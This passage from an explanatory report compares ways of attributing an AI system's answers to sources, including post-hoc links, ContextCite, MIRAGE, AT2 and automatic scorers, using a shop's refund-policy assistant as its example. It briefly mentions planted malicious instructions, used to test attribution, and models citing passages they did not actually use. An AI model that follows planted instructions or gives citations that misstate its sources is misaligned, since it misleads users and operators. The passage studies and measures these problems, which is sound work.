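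Putting a citation in its own field doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the sentence or that the model used it. The shop would need to check these citations just as it would visible markers.

### Adding links to a finished answer

Post-hoc attribution requires no extra output from the generator and avoids any loss of quality from inline citations. The system splits the finished answer into statements and looks for a passage that matches each one, preferably among those it retrieved for the question. Ideally, it also checks that the passage supports the statement before linking them.

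Saxena and colleagues compared citing sources during generation with adding citations afterwards. They tested four versions of each: a plain prompt, a fine-tuned model, a system with retrieval, and an "advanced" system with further steps, such as reasoning before citing or checking each citation. All but one used Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives their main results, apparently for the advanced systems.

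| Dataset | Task | Coverage, during → after | Correctness, during → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Open questions with short passages | 37% → 75% | 21% → 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | Questions about long documents | 65% → 78% | 12% → 12% |
| REASONS | Citing scientific papers | 97% → 99% | 27% → 26% |
| FEVER | Checking factual claims | 27% → 74% | 94% → 75% |

Coverage is the share of citations in a reference list that appear in the response. "Correctness" here is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall, measured against the same kind of list, so it differs from what this report calls citation correctness.

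Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, but it is clear only on FEVER. On ALCE, citing afterwards doubled both scores, and on the other two datasets correctness barely differed. The FEVER result is also hard to interpret, because the researchers define coverage and recall in almost the same words. If the two were the same, coverage of 27 percent would limit correctness to about 43 percent even with perfect precision. The reported correctness is 94 percent, so the researchers must have calculated coverage and recall differently.

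The systems also differed in more than when they cited. The advanced systems had different procedures for finding and checking evidence, and on FEVER the systems that cited after generation received a fixed statement, whereas the others had to write one. Retrieval seems to have mattered more than timing. Among methods that cited during generation, adding retrieval raised correctness on FEVER from 27 to 77 percent and coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11 to 58 percent.

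Two library specialists also checked 100 answers for each method and dataset. In the answers with citations added afterwards, the cited evidence supported every claim in 78 percent, but 37 percent had citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection. For the other answers, the figures were 69 and 41 percent. These averages include methods without retrieval. A shop that links only to passages in its own retrieval log can't link to an invented document.

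It can still link to the wrong policy, such as policy A for "You have 60 days". The customer's only clue to the error would be the date in the link's title.

### Exact quotations and failed retries

The June 2026 study by Yeginbergen and colleagues allows a second comparison, with newer models. Their main methods put the quotations in a fixed format that an application could remove before showing the answer. They also tested a post-hoc method, in which Gemma 3 12B wrote an ordinary answer and a search then picked out supporting sentences.

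In the table, the first number in each cell measures whether the method cited the right documents, and the second whether it found the right text within them. Both are F1 scores out of 100. The last three rows are for Qwen3 8B.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer, sources found afterwards | 93.7 / 75.1 | 47.4 / 16.8 | 82.5 / 32.7 |
| Inline, prompt only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
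| Inline, lenient system | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Inline, strict system | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |

The plain answers therefore had the best source records on two of the three datasets. When Gemma wrote the inline citations as well, the post-hoc method was better at finding the right documents on all three. This is encouraging for teams that want natural prose with links, but ASQA was an easy test, averaging 1.6 documents per question. BioASQ had five, and none of the methods in the table scored above 25 on it for finding the right text. The best result in the study was 44.0, from ReClaim, an earlier method focused on quoting the evidence rather than identifying the document.

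Document order also affected which sources the model cited. On BioASQ, more than 80 percent of the inline citations were to the first two of the five documents. If the shop's search ranked the current policy third, the model might be less likely to cite it.

Enforcing exact quotations also meant that a single wrong word could make the strict system restart the whole answer, up to three times. In one example, the model wrote "responsive" where the document had "responsible". The lenient system would have corrected the quotation.

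If every retry failed, the user saw only "Cannot answer using provided documents". This happened at the high rates reported earlier on ASQA, on about 18 percent of ExpertQA questions under both systems, and on 3.5 percent (lenient) and 5 percent (strict) of BioASQ questions. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some documents didn't state the answer explicitly enough to quote.

For a shop that wants natural answers, a reply that mentions the documents and contains no answer is the worst failure. A post-hoc system could instead leave the sentence without a link. The customer would get an answer, though possibly an unsupported one, so the shop should also record which sentences have no link.

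### ContextCite on three passages

*ContextCite* estimates which passages the model used by removing parts of the context and measuring how this changes the probability that the model generates a given statement. Links added after the answer is written don't provide this information.

Suppose the shop's assistant receives policy A, policy B and a leaflet on boot care, and writes "You have 30 days". Keeping or removing each of the three passages gives eight combinations. For each one, the model calculates the probability *p* of the original statement rather than writing a new answer. The method converts *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), because a simple linear model fits log-odds better than probabilities. In this invented example, the leaflet makes no difference, so each row covers two combinations.

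| Policies kept | Probability of "You have 30 days" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| B only | 0.98 | 3.9 |
| A only | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| Neither | 0.30 | −0.8 |

The method then fits a linear model:

predicted log-odds = *b* + *w*(A) × *v*(A) + *w*(B) × *v*(B) + *w*(leaflet) × *v*(leaflet)

Each *v* is 1 if its passage is present and 0 if it isn't, and *b* is a constant. When all eight combinations are used, the best weight for a passage is the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. For policy B, that is (2.2 + 3.9)/2 − (−3.9 − 0.8)/2, or 5.4. Policy A has a weight of −2.4 and the leaflet has a weight of 0. The model wrote "30 days" because of policy B, while policy A made that answer less likely.

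The last row shows how often the model would give this answer without any policy. The 30 percent reflects how common 30-day limits are. For the promise that refunds take five working days, the probability might stay high even with both policies removed. The shop would then know that the model could have written the sentence from parametric knowledge, but not whether it did.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of passages grows, so *ContextCite* tests a random selection. It usually scores individual sentences. Because most statements depend on only a few of them, it fits the weights with LASSO, which sets small weights to zero. In one example, 32 combinations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

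The researchers tested *ContextCite* on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the sentences with the highest scores and measured how far the statement's probability fell. With 32 runs, it matched or beat the alternatives, including text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, the method ranked them as the most influential text more than 95 percent of the time.

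The method's main drawback is that it needs 32 to 256 extra passes through the model. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces sources in conversations with AI agents, used 64 passes per use of the method, compared with one for methods based on attention. In one set, the median conversation had 77 sentences, so there were more weights to estimate than measurements, and the fit gave most sentences a weight of zero. A shop could use the method for complaints or a sample of answers, but probably not for every answer. The shop would also need a model that reports the probability of a given text, which not every hosted service does.

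### When two passages contain the same fact

Both of the shop's policies promise a full refund. Suppose either one is enough to raise the log-odds of that statement from −1 to 3. Removing only one policy changes nothing, because the other is still there. A method that removes one passage at a time would therefore give both policies a score of 0, as if the model had used neither. *ContextCite* sometimes removes both, so it would give each a weight of about 2. These weights are more informative, although a sum of weights can't express that either policy is enough on its own.

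Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that existing methods have no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when passages interact in such ways. Their algorithm estimates the effect of removing each token, or each passage, to within an error proportional to *ε*. The number of model evaluations it needs is proportional to:

√(ln(1/*ε*)) ÷ *ε*

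This number of evaluations doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm of the same general kind can work with substantially fewer. The guarantee requires a condition called stability, which roughly means that the output changes smoothly as parts of the prompt are gradually removed. Each evaluation involves calculating derivatives, so it takes more computation than an ordinary pass through the model. Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small retrieval task with Llama 3.2 1B.

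The guarantee wouldn't help with the refund promise, because the algorithm estimates the effect of removing one passage, and the exact effect is still 0 for each policy.

### Using the model's internal state

Other methods need fewer passes through the model because they use information from inside it. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) introduced one called MIRAGE in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It first measures how much the model's prediction for each word of the answer changes when the context is missing. In the boots answer, "30" would probably be among the words whose predictions change most. For each of these words, MIRAGE then calculates which parts of the context favoured it over the word the model would otherwise have chosen.

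In a test close to what a shop would want, Qi and colleagues had two 7-billion-parameter models answer questions with citations, deleted the markers, and used MIRAGE to find sources for the same sentences. MIRAGE's citation F1 was 45.6 for Zephyr, compared with 30.6 for the model's own citations. For Llama 2, the scores were almost equal, at 27.6 and 26.0. Both models had left more than half of their sentences uncited, so their own citations were easy to beat.

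On a set of 1,144 short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 83.4 percent of the time, or 86.7 percent after calibration on 142 labelled examples. A large inference model with machine translation agreed 84.2 percent of the time. The labels record which documents support an answer, so these figures don't measure whether MIRAGE identifies what the model used. The method needs two forward passes, plus a backward pass for each selected word, which takes more computation. It also needs access to the model's weights, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

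Using attention weights takes less computation, since the model produces them anyway, but a simple average of them is unreliable. In the tests of *ContextCite*, it worked almost as well as the full method on Llama 3 8B but poorly on Phi-3 mini. Models have many attention heads, which each distribute attention differently, and only some of them indicate the source of an answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learned how much to count each head by removing parts of the context from 2,000 training examples.

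The resulting method, AT2, was about as accurate as using many removals to fit a new linear model for every answer. Training took the equivalent of 64,000 passes, but each attribution afterwards took less than half the time of a single pass. After about 2,000 answers, a method that needs 32 passes per answer would have used as much compute as AT2, including AT2's training.

The method in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) uses only one attention head and no extra passes. It beat several others on questions whose answers appear word for word in the context. But when a model answered from parametric knowledge, the head still pointed to the place in the context where the answer belonged, including in some tests where a meaningless symbol had replaced the answer. The shop might therefore see policy B highlighted for "five working days"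 even if the model had learned the figure in training, which is the same mistake as a post-rationalized citation. AT2 may be less prone to this because it learned from actual removals, but a developer would need to test it.

### Automatic scores that fail on new data

If answers have no citations, an operator can monitor them by running an automatic scorer on each answer and its retrieved passages. A post-hoc system can also use a scorer to decide which links to keep. In a June 2026 audit of eight such scorers, Ding and colleagues found that none performed close to the best on every dataset.

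The table shows four of them. A score of 0.5 again means chance, and 1 is perfect. BERTScore compares the meanings of words in the two texts, and MiniCheck is a checker built for this task.

| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | Inference model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
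| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Answer length doesn't explain the inference model's failure on LFQA, because that model had the highest score on HAGRID, where the answers are also long. The reason may be HAGRID's much shorter evidence, but the audit couldn't establish this. On ExpertQA, every scorer was close to useless.

Choosing a scorer by its average on other datasets didn't work either. When Ding and colleagues picked the best scorer on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, it scored 0.172 lower on average than the best scorer for that dataset. Always using MiniCheck would have scored only 0.044 lower.

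A language model judge was more dependable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and failed to return a valid score for 15 percent of items. Agreement between two judges isn't a safe reason to trust their scores, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed strongly with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately with people (about 0.47).

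The audit also suggests that a post-hoc system may need two scorers, one to find the passage a sentence came from and another to check whether a passage supports a claim. On ASQA, a measure of similar meaning found the right passage 93 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for an inference model. But inference models were among the best at checking support for short claims. The wrong passages in the ASQA test came from other questions, so the result doesn't show whether a scorer could distinguish two versions of the same policy.

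The shop would therefore have to test its scorer on a sample of real answers that its staff had labelled, including some based on outdated policies. It would also have to check each document's date separately, because a scorer measures only whether a document supports the answer.

### What readers and operators can trace

The table compares five designs. In the last one, "spoken attribution", the answer itself includes the source's name, whether it is shown on a screen or read aloud. None of these studies tested voice interfaces or copied text, so the table's entries for both are inferences from where each design keeps the source.

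| Design | What the reader can trace | What the operator can trace | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression alone | Nothing. | At best, a distinctive detail such as "60 days". | A wrong answer looks and sounds like a right one. Copied text has no sign of its origin. |
| Suppression with a retrieval log | Nothing directly. The reader can ask staff to look up the conversation. | The passages that the model received, but not the ones it used. | The log lists both policies. Staff may be unable to match a copied or remembered sentence to a conversation. |
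| Post-hoc links | A passage that appears to support each linked statement. | The same links and, if saved, the passages that the search considered. | A link can lead to an outdated policy that supports a wrong answer. A voice assistant can't display links, and copying as plain text removes them. |
| Structured citations | Whatever the interface shows, such as a title and a quotation. | A saved record of each statement and its cited text. | The model may omit a citation or cite a passage it didn't use. The fields disappear in speech and copied text unless the application adds them. |
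| Spoken attribution | The document's name and perhaps its date, though the reader has to find it. | The named document, if the shop saves the answer. | The model may name the wrong document, and the name doesn't identify a passage. Frequent mentions make speech tedious. The name survives copying if it is in the copied sentence. |

The shop could combine these designs by saving structured citations for every answer, displaying them on its website, and having the assistant name a policy in the answer when its date matters. A customer who phones about the boots would then hear "Under our June 2025 policy, you have 30 days", and the assistant could offer to send a link. If the customer copied that sentence into an email, the recipient would know which policy to ask for.
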